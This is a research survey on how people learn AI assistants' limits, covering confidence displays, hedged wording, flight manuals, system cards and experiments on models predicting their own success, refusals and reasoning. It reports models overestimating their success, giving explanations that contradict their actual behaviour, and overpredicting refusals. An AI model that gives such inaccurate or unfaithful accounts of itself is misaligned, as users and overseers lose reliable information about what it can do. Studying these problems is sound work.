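With *m* at 50 percent and *r* at 60 percent, the manual's warning reaches her 30 percent of the time. A mark beside the answer requires neither step, but it has to appear when the answer is wrong (probability *s*) and she has to notice it (probability *n*), so it reaches her with probability *s* × *n*. If the mark appears on only a third of the errors, it does little more than the manual, even if she notices every mark.

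Good timing is also not enough by itself. In Skitka's second experiment, the same word, "Verify", appeared beside every directive, right or wrong, exactly when students had to decide, and it made no difference.

### Icing and braking

The best-known test of a signal that changes comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and help the pilot deal with it. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence rating for its own performance.

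Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer icing stalls, in which ice causes the wing or tail to lose lift. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This matters because the recoveries from tail and wing stalls are nearly opposite, so a pilot who persists with a wrong diagnosis makes the stall worse. The pilots with the updated display also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. McGuirl and Sarter conclude that the display improved performance and the calibration of trust. However, the groups differed in detail as well as timing, since the updated display gave information about the case at hand and the other group had a single average.

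Seppelt and Lee came closer to isolating timing, in a driving simulator with 24 people. Every driver heard beforehand that the adaptive cruise control could use no more than a third of the car's braking power, enough to lose about 10 kilometres per hour each second. Half the design added a small screen on the dashboard that showed how near the system was to that limit. Two quantities describe the danger:

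time headway = distance to the car ahead ÷ own speed

time to collision = distance to the car ahead ÷ (own speed − speed of the car ahead)

A car travelling at 25 metres per second, 37.5 metres behind another, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car ahead slows to 20 metres per second, the headway is initially unchanged, but the cars will collide in 7.5 seconds unless the following car brakes. On the screen, a yellow shape sank as headway fell, grew taller as the time to collision shortened, and widened as the closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle when the driver was gaining on the car ahead and a trapezoid when that car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the braking limit, but nobody told the drivers what the lines meant.

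In heavy traffic, the car ahead repeatedly braked harder than the cruise control could. Drivers without the screen reacted more slowly as these episodes became more severe. Drivers with it reacted at a consistent and generally faster speed, and braked in more of the episodes. Drivers without the screen had five collisions and drivers with it had none, but this is weaker evidence than the reaction times. Seppelt and Lee give a *p* value of .025 for the difference in collisions, whereas a simple exact test on five collisions gives about .06, and one careless driver could have had several of them.

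Both groups kept the cruise control on for about two-thirds of the time when it was working properly. Unlike in most studies of disclaimers, drivers with the screen intervened better at the system's limit and showed no sign of using it less when it worked.

The screen had no such benefit in rain, when the radar sometimes lost the car ahead. The shape faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and froze whenever the radar failed. Seppelt and Lee think the fading hid the freeze, which was the more useful cue. But drivers with and without the screen tended to switch off the cruise control in the rain, so they encountered few failures. They could already see the rain, so they may not have needed the screen to indicate it.

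The researchers tested whether a continuous display takes attention from the road, as critics worry, by having drivers listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions about them. In rain, drivers with the screen began answering after 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for drivers without it (*p* = .033). In traffic, the times were 3.2 and 4.5 seconds (*p* = .059). Drivers with the screen answered no less accurately. At least on this measure, the screen seems to have reduced the work of driving.

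A live alert can also help people who don't know that a limit exists. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, reported on early owners of adaptive cruise control. Only two of them understood that their own car's system did not detect stopped vehicles, yet only one driver failed to respond to the system's alerts in critical events that exceeded its limits. But a system that cannot detect a stopped car cannot alert the driver to one, so for that limit the driver has to rely on what she already knows.

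### Confidence beside a chatbot's answer

The cruise control could compare its braking with a fixed limit. It is much harder to measure whether an AI's answer about a lease is right, so designers usually show an estimate of the AI's confidence instead.

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six forms of support with 108 people, who answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with one of the forms of support. At the second step, they followed the AI with very little regard for whether it was right. When it was wrong, people who had started with the right answer gave it up in 94 of 203 cases (46 percent). When it was right, people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42 percent).

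One group of 18 then saw the AI's confidence alongside their own. Their accuracy rose significantly (*p* = .004), but their ratings of trust and reliability did not change significantly. Groups who used the third step to give the AI feedback or answer its questions showed no significant gain in accuracy, which is some evidence that the improvement did not come just from a third look at the question. With 18 people in a group, the result is promising but tentative.

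A far larger experiment gives less cause for optimism. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about the care of a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. One wrong answer recommended up to 7,400 milligrams of the drug a day, when the correct maximum was 2,400. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw a confidence label, a percentage (85 or 30), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing more or less doubt.

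People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. Showing high rather than low confidence therefore raised ratings about as much as giving a correct rather than incorrect answer, and both effects were small. Even when the confidence shown was low, people on average rated the answer closer to accurate than inaccurate.

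The type of indicator explained less than half a percent of the variation in any of these ratings. Its effect on trust disappeared once Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was correct. Participants didn't have to act on the answer, so the experiment can't show how many would have watered the plant every day. It suggests that a small label changes first impressions only slightly.

People disagree about what confidence means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its work, so she didn't need to. A label such as "85 percent confident" is meant to guide users' checking, but it would give her a reason not to check. Several people switched between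 meanings within one interview.

Users also seem to prefer evidence to a confidence score. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users and found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways to verify an answer. Looking things up online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common. The interviewees also liked having sources to verify answers, but one admitted that she probably wouldn't check them if she were in a rush.

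### How a model words its doubt

Small differences in wording also matter when a chatbot expresses doubt within its answer. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues from the same year, in which people answering medical questions relied less on answers hedged with a personal pronoun than on answers hedged without one. "I'm not sure, but it may be safe" would thus make people more cautious than "It may be safe." The pronoun may make it clear that the system is unsure. Someone who reads an impersonal hedge could conclude that doctors are unsure too and see no point in looking further.

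Zhou and colleagues tested the same hedges in different settings, with 50 new participants in each of three experiments. In a quiz game, people saw a question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I believe it's" or "I'm certain it's". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing them if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later for no points. The phrases came from nine language models that newer ones have since replaced.

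People relied significantly less on a moderately confident phrase when it came from a system that normally sounded certain than when it came from one that normally sounded unsure. They also relied about 10 percent more on replies to questions that involved calculation, even when the wording was equally confident. The tenant might therefore accept an "I believe it's" answer about a rent increase but check one about her notice period.

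A greeting also raised reliance, but by less than 2 percent on average. Reliance differed by as much as 30 percent between people who came to see the greeting system as more competent and those who did not. This difference is a correlation, and the greeting did not cause all of it.

The quiz shows how wording changes people's willingness to rely on an AI, but not whether they rely on it in the right cases, because the answers stayed hidden. The result still makes warnings hard to standardise, since the same sentence can mean something different from a cautious model than from its more confident successor.

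Users can also learn about a limit mid-task, when they run into it. In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) recruited 56 people to find recipes by talking to an agent, and analysed results from 52. Each person had three conversations. When the basic agent didn't understand a request, it asked the person to repeat it. The other agent explained what it had understood or what it could do. If someone kept adding ingredients one by one, it also mentioned once that they could name several together.

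After each conversation, people judged whether the agent had each of six abilities, two of which it lacked. Scores ranged from −6 (all six wrong) to 6 (all six right).

| | Basic agent | Agent that explained its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Score after first conversation | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| Score after second | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| Score after third | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Average words per utterance | 4.80 | 5.61 |

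The scores improved over time in both groups and never differed significantly between them. But people who heard the explanations spoke in significantly longer sentences, apparently because they put more requirements into each one. This somewhat supports giving timely information, since people seem to have used it without being able to recite it afterwards. It supports stating limits less strongly, because most of what they learned was about what the agent could do.

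People often learned little from running into a limit. When asked about the two abilities the agent lacked, they most often answered "I do not know". One person had asked the agent to read a recipe aloud and it had not done so, but this person would not conclude that it couldn't, because it had misheard other requests. A plain statement that the agent cannot read recipes aloud would have removed the doubt.

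### What an inaccurate signal does

Users who vary their reliance from case to case according to a live signal benefit only if the signal varies with the system's accuracy. Suppose a tenant and an AI assistant each answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions about leases. The assistant is right on 95 of the first hundred and 55 of the second, while the tenant, working alone, is right on 70 of each. The assistant shows high confidence on 100 of the questions and low confidence on the other 100. The tenant follows the assistant when its confidence is high and her own judgement when it is low.

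| Confidence signal | Correct on high-confidence questions | Correct on low-confidence questions | Total, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; she always follows the assistant | – | – | 150 |
| High on the first hundred, low on the second | 95 | 70 | 165 |
| High and low at random | 75 | 70 | 145 |
| Low on the first hundred, high on the second | 55 | 70 | 125 |

With an accurate confidence signal, the user gets 15 more answers right than she would by following the assistant every time. With a random signal, she gets five fewer right, because it leads her to use her own judgement on questions where the assistant was more reliable. If the assistant is most confident where it is weakest, she gets 25 fewer right. An overall accuracy figure could not have these effects, because it is the same for all 200 questions.

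Users may not notice such a fault on their own. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, a high-confidence signal raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones, and the difference was not significant.

People may lose trust in a system once they discover an error. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer was correct, trust rose by 0.45 points on a five-point scale for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. The researchers also found that confident errors caused larger falls, and they recommend that designers choose cautious indicators. Part of that extra fall may reflect a higher starting point, since the high-confidence signal had already raised people's trust. But if an indicator shows low confidence for too many right answers, people reject those answers.

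Earlier work that Zhou and colleagues cite suggests that people who began with an overconfident system kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its confidence had come to match its accuracy.

A chatbot can also accidentally mislead users about what it can do. The recipe agent in the study by Reimann and colleagues could not select recipes by season. If someone asked for a winter recipe with carrots, it searched only for carrots. But the language model that polished its replies sometimes mentioned winter too, which gave the person good reason to think the agent had also searched by season.

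### Warnings that repeat

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. A disclaimer under every answer fits this description well, because it never changes and ignoring it usually has no consequences. Habituation may explain why no student in the database course mentioned the tutor's disclaimer.

Ignoring warnings can also be a sensible response to false alarms. If an assistant is wrong on a proportion *e* of its answers, and a signal marks a proportion *s* of the wrong answers and *f* of the right ones, then

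share of marks that are justified = (*e* × *s*) ÷ (*e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*)

Suppose the assistant gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the signal marks 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the right ones. The tenant sees 135 marks, of which 40, or 30 percent, are on wrong answers. If a better model gets only ten answers wrong and the signal marks the same percentages, she sees 107 marks, of which eight are on wrong answers. More than nine in ten marks are now false alarms, so she has more reason to ignore them even though the signal is no worse. A permanent disclaimer in effect marks every answer, so only 5 percent of its marks are on wrong answers with the first model and 1 percent with the second.

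Designers can respond by showing a signal less often. The recipe agent gave its tip about ingredients only to people who had not used the feature, and did not repeat it. However, marking fewer answers usually leaves more errors unmarked.

Seppelt and Lee chose the opposite approach, a display that is always on but never interrupts. They argue that drivers who watch it in ordinary traffic learn what normal operation looks like, so they spot trouble sooner than they would with an alarm that sounds only in an emergency. Their drivers could meet up to 44 failures in a 20-minute drive, which gave them good reason to keep watching. In an ordinary car, the shape might go for weeks without crossing its dashed lines, and the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would still be watching when it did.

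## How engineers and models arrive at a statement of limits

A statement of limits can mislead even a careful user if it is wrong. The tenant might read in a manual that her assistant misreads about one date in ten on scanned leases, or the assistant might add to its answer that it may have misread a particular date. The manual's figure depends on tests engineers ran beforehand. The assistant's warning is useful only if the model has some way to distinguish misread dates from correctly read ones.

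### A speed limit in a flight manual

Aviation has one of the most formal procedures for writing down limits. The FAA (2014), the American aviation regulator, requires manufacturers to supply a flight manual with every airliner. The manual must contain the aircraft's operating limitations and any other information pilots need to operate it safely because of its design or handling.

One of these limitations is the maximum operating speed. Air loads grow with speed, and a wing or tail can start to flutter, a vibration that can break it apart. Engineers therefore first choose a higher speed, the design dive speed, which the structure must withstand. To decide how far this should be above cruising speed, they calculate, among other things, how much speed the aircraft would gain if it tipped 7.5 degrees below its flight path and stayed there for 20 seconds before the pilot pulled up. Test pilots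 then fly the aircraft at very high speed to check for flutter and confirm that a crew can recover from an upset. The maximum operating speed must be low enough that a crew is very unlikely to reach the dive speed by accident.

Little of this work appears in the manual. The FAA's *Operating limitations* (2023) requires the manual to give the speed and forbid pilots to exceed it deliberately in climb, cruise or descent, unless authorised for flight tests or training. Pilots can obey this rule without understanding flutter. The airspeed indicator shows them how close they are to the limit, whereas the tenant has no instrument that shows when her assistant is about to misread a date.

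The manufacturer has to verify the limitations, and the FAA has to approve them. In Cessna's manual for the Model 525, a small business jet, the limitations section is marked "FAA approved" and gives a document number and the aircraft configuration it covers. Revisions are just as formal. The FAA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), a guide for manufacturers, opens with a chart of the 1997 pages to remove and the dated pages that replace them. If a limitation proves wrong, the manufacturer has to correct it, and the FAA can order operators to change their manuals.

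### System cards

The nearest AI counterpart is the system card, a report in which a developer describes how it tested a model, what it found and which safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, a 2026 system card, describes an extra safeguard outside the model that is intended to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. OpenAI also restricts sexual content and gore further for users it believes may be under 18. These limits are rules, and the stricter one depends on a guess about the user's age, so an adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a teenager will face restrictions meant for minors.

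Developers also publish limits in less formal places, such as release notes. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, its *Model Release Notes* set a clear task boundary by stating that the model could not generate images. The notes on a voice update from the same month said that the voice might, on rare occasions, produce sounds resembling adverts or background music. This is closer to a description of behaviour, but "rare" does not give users an error rate.

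OpenAI writes and publishes these documents itself, and no regulator approves the wording the way the FAA approves a flight manual. The product can also change unintentionally. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking setting for GPT-5.2, which controls how long the model works on an answer. It restored the setting on 4 February and recorded the mistake in its release notes.

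A model's behaviour may also differ from its published rules. OpenAI sets out how it intends its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, people need clear expectations of how AI systems are meant to behave. But when OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent, even with the developers' own models as judges. Users who assume a model will never do what such a document rules out will sometimes be wrong.

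### What the Boeing 737 MAX manuals left out

Formal review doesn't guarantee a complete manual. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, one flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020, preliminary findings). A second, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

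In both accidents, a false sensor reading triggered a flight-control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. Pilots needed to know about this operating limit, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

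Pilots use more than one manual. *CS 25.1581 General*, from the European aviation regulator EASA, defines the flight manual as an approved document containing limitations and procedures, and lists the flight crew operating manual as a separate term. The manufacturer writes the operating manual to explain the aircraft's systems in more detail, so a description of MCAS would have belonged there.

The House committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), traces how Boeing came to leave MCAS out of the operating manual and pilot training. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to allow the omission, arguing that MCAS would work in the background, and only far outside normal flight. That same month, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and allowed it to move the tail surface further. The FAA staff who agreed to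 the omission did not know about this change.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise an unexpected movement of the tail surface and respond within four seconds, although one pilot in its own simulator tests had taken more than ten. The committee's majority staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management, and poor oversight by the FAA.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add to the flight manual a procedure for when a false sensor reading pushed the nose down. The correction did not make the aircraft safe, and a second crash followed four months later. Boeing was held accountable for the omission in January 2021, when it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about MCAS.

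Reviewers can check the limits engineers write down, but they may have no reason to ask about a limit that is missing. AI developers have the same problem, because a system card can include only the failures that someone looked for and chose to report.

### Where a model's account of itself comes from

Much of what a model writes about itself comes from instructions that engineers place at the start of a conversation. For example, Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.1 a list of the products where people can use Claude and the names of Anthropic's most recent models. Anthropic also tells Claude that a user can switch models partway through a conversation, so earlier messages in which the assistant identifies itself as a different model may be accurate. Claude could not reliably work this out from the messages alone.

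A model can use its instructions to tell users about its rules, tools and product features. For example, a model told not to draft eviction notices can tell a tenant about that rule. The model chooses the words, but the engineers supply the content, so the statement is only as accurate and current as their instructions.

A model can also learn about its limits from training. Most of the text it learns from was written before it existed, but developers may add examples of how it should describe itself. It can learn useful general warnings this way, such as that language models sometimes invent citations, but it can't learn about changes made after training. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI removed canvas, a tool for writing and coding, from GPT-5.5 Instant. A model trained before that date might keep offering canvas unless someone retrained it or changed its instructions.

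A model may also have some access to its own internal states. It might process a blurred date differently from a clear one, and that difference might influence what it writes next. If so, "I'm not sure about this date" could carry information that no engineer wrote in advance. This would help the tenant judge a particular answer, but it wouldn't give her an error rate.

To find an error rate, someone has to count errors. Suppose engineers give the assistant 400 dates from scanned leases and it misreads 40. The measured error rate is 10 percent, and the usual 95 percent confidence interval is

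0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400), or about 7 to 13 percent

The assistant has no such record when it talks to the tenant. It doesn't see other users' conversations, and nobody has marked its past answers for it. If it writes that it misreads one date in ten, the figure came from its instructions, from its training or from a guess.

### Predicting success before an attempt

A model might still have a rough sense of what it can do. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* with 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed a model each task, asked for the probability, as a percentage, that it would succeed, and separately had it attempt the task. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

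Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted which tasks they would solve with somewhat better than chance accuracy. More capable models were generally no better at this, although the Claude models showed an improving trend. The researchers turned off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before answering, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while making its prediction.

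They then offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit in dollars from accepting is

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

If a model estimates a 70 percent chance of success, its expected gain from accepting a contract is 40 cents. But the researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models' decisions were mostly consistent with their own estimates, but they earned less than they could have because those estimates were too high.

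Experiencing failure helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious overall, but no better at telling feasible tasks from impossible ones. The extra caution raised its profits because it could already tell to some extent which tasks were harder. A general warning can help users in the same way if they already sense which answers are weak.

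In a third experiment, models estimated their chances after every step of longer software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the work progressed, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. Some of the measured overconfidence could come from faulty benchmark tests that reject correct repairs and count them as failures.

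Newer models still overestimate their abilities. Before models had taken any action, *Blind Spots* (2026) asked them to predict their success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer.

| Model | Overestimate on the easier benchmark | Overestimate on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

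All the models lowered their predictions for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Their predictions therefore contained some information about difficulty, but a user who took them literally would have overestimated how often the models would succeed.

Broad claims about a model's skill seem less useful than the model's uncertainty about a particular case. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's rating of its own skill, based on a description of the task, was a comparatively unreliable guide to its performance. Performance varied widely even between tasks based on the same data, so "good at medical questions" would be too coarse a description. The models' risk estimates for individual cases were poorly calibrated, but in many tasks a model was more accurate on cases where its estimate was more extreme.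 In those tasks, a user could have checked the answers with less extreme estimates first.

People are not necessarily better than language models at predicting their own accuracy. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and colleagues in which language models did this about as well as people, or better, on trivia and hand-drawn pictures. Engineers who guessed a system's error rate without testing it would probably make mistakes too.

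### Predicting refusals

Models do better when the limit is a rule about what they will refuse. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, gave four models 300 requests on sensitive topics such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, each in three wordings. A model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a new conversation with no memory of its prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with requests grouped by how often that model refused them.

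| How often the model refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 percent | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40 percent | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80 percent | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100 percent | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |

The accuracy figures in the middle rows are less impressive than they look. With three wordings per request, the model usually refused once and answered twice for requests in the 20–40 percent group. Always predicting an answer would have been right about 67 percent of the time, so GPT-5.2's 66 percent shows no useful ability to predict its own behavior on these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did somewhat better than 67 percent.

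Llama's low score has a different cause. It distinguished fairly well between requests it would answer and those it would refuse, but it predicted refusal far too often. A user who believed those predictions would give up on questions Llama would have answered.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to about 85 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right. Only 76.3 percent of the predictions that Llama rated this highly were right. GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating even to most of its wrong predictions, so a user could not have used that rating to spot them.

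The scores also depend on what counts as a refusal. Models often decline part of a request and help with the rest, and Gondil counted these partial refusals as refusals. If only complete refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9 to 56.8 percent. Users who ask whether a model will help with a request may therefore need a more detailed answer than yes or no.

Gondil interprets the results as a form of introspection. But a model could make many of these predictions from having learned in training which requests assistants usually refuse, without using any information about its own state. The experiment did not test whether a different model could have predicted the same refusals equally well.

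### Explaining an answer

A model may also explain what led it to an answer. If the assistant tells the tenant that it took "thirty days" from clause 12, she knows where to look. But if the figure came from the model's general idea of what leases say, she will look in the wrong place. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. For instance, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its judgement. Five other AI models then predicted its judgement of a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without it. The two patients differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including some about income,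 staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

The explanations helped observers predict the answers of every model tested, raising their accuracy by about 4 to 11 percentage points. These gains were 11 to 37 percent of the maximum possible improvement. For example, observers who predict 70 percent of answers correctly without an explanation and 80 percent with one have gained 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33 percent.

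Explanations misled all five observers in 6.4 percent of cases for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, contrary to the principle it had given.

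Mayne and colleagues also had other models explain the same answers. The answering model's own explanations helped observers more than the other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues instead that these explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Even asking for an explanation can change how well a model performs.

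Both views may be partly right. An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if the model has not inspected how it produced them. Someone explaining a snap decision may work backwards from her general preferences, and she will still usually guess better than a stranger. A model could do something similar, since its answer and its explanation come from the same training. An explanation can therefore help the tenant decide what to check, but it doesn't prove how the assistant reached its answer. The observers in the experiment were AI models, so the results don't show how people would use the explanations.

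### What developers ask models to tell users

Developers now give models explicit guidance on how to describe their limits. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists ways to reduce the harm from an assistant's errors. These include expressing uncertainty and "providing users with the information they need to make their own informed decisions". On 18 August 2026, OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

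In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and behaviour it wants from Claude. The constitution asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or a lack of knowledge where relevant, and to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

A model can follow the request to mention a restriction if the restriction is in its instructions. Acknowledging a lack of knowledge is harder because the model must first recognise the gap, and the experiments on predicted success suggest that models often fail to do so. Guidance can lead a model to express doubt more often without making the doubt more accurate. For example, the disclaimers GPT-4 wrote in the database course were typically very general.

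Developers can also make a model express doubt less often. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would reduce unnecessary caveats that interrupted conversations. If the tenant saw fewer warnings after such an update, she couldn't tell whether the assistant had become more accurate or was just warning her less.

Engineers and models can also produce a statement of limits together. Engineers could measure how often the assistant misreads scanned dates and put the figure in its instructions, and the model could mention it whenever someone uploads a scan. A tenant who uploads a scanned lease would then not have to remember a manual or recognise that its warning applied to her. The model would only have to recognise a scan, which should be much easier than recognising its own mistake. The developer would still need to repeat the test for each new model and check that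 the model gives the warning when it should.

| | Engineer-written | Model-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests can establish error rates, but engineers may miss or leave out a limit | Fairly good for clear rules about refusals; too optimistic about success on tasks |
| Specificity | Usually describes a kind of case | Can address the answer at hand, but is often general |
| Stability | Stays the same until someone revises it | Can change between runs or after an update |
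| Timeliness | Can fall behind the product | Appears at the time of use, but may draw on old information |
| Accountability | The company answers for the text; for flight manuals, a regulator also approves the limitations | The developer answers for the product, but usually nobody has reviewed the particular statement |

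## How people respond to explanations a model writes

If a tenant asks an AI assistant why she owes thirty days' notice, it might answer that clause 12 of her lease sets the period. Most experiments on model-written text test explanations like this, which give reasons to believe an answer is right, and few test how people respond when a model describes where it tends to fail.

Some findings about explanations probably apply to statements of limits too. The model writes both in the same fluent prose, and a reader in a hurry may judge either by its length or tone. If people rarely open a source to check an explanation, they may not open it to check a warning either. But the two may affect reliance in opposite directions, because an explanation gives readers a reason to accept an answer, while a statement of limits gives them a reason to doubt it. The closest evidence comes from experiments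 in which a model also described its uncertainty or argued against its own answer.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between whether an explanation is faithful, whether people find it coherent, and whether it helps them do what they want to do. An explanation can be easy to follow and still be neither faithful nor helpful.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

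For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases and wrong in 13, and in one case it gave none. Participants' final answers agreed with 33 of the right answers and nine of the wrong ones. They then tried the questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, but gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Nine of the 16 took ChatGPT's explanations as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answers, an assumption the researchers did not make.

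In the main experiment, 308 participants in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented assistant called Theta was right on half the questions. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity. Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

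| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 percent | 78.2 percent |
| With explanation | 78.2 percent | 82.8 percent |
| With sources | 73.4 percent | 68.2 percent |
| With both | 79.9 percent | 76.9 percent |

Participants did not first answer on their own, so these figures reflect both reliance and what people already believed. The researchers also chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, which probably explains why people who saw only an answer agreed with more wrong answers than right ones.

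Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase over-reliance, which fits the table, but explanations didn't make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With answers alone, people agreed with right answers 11 points less often than with wrong ones. With explanations, the gap shrank to about 5 points, and with sources, people agreed with right answers 5 points more often than with wrong ones.

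The best format also depends on how often the assistant is right. For an assistant that is right on a proportion *r* of questions, and assuming the rates in the table stay the same, the percentage of questions people answer correctly is

with sources: 73.4 × *r* + 31.8 × (1 − *r*)

with both: 79.9 × *r* + 23.1 × (1 − *r*)

People answer more accurately with sources alone when the assistant is right less than about 57 percent of the time, and with both sources and an explanation when it is right more often than that. With an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, people would answer about 69 percent of questions correctly with sources alone and 74 percent with both, although with both they would accept more of its wrong answers. The rates at which people accept right and wrong answers might well change with a more accurate assistant, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

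Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in ways that showed the answer was wrong. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which put Brazil at just under half. People still agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those that had consistent ones (*p* = .002). The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

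Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent of those who had sources but ignored them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. Most of those who opened a source still gave the wrong answer, although the researchers had found the sources real, relevant and generally accurate.

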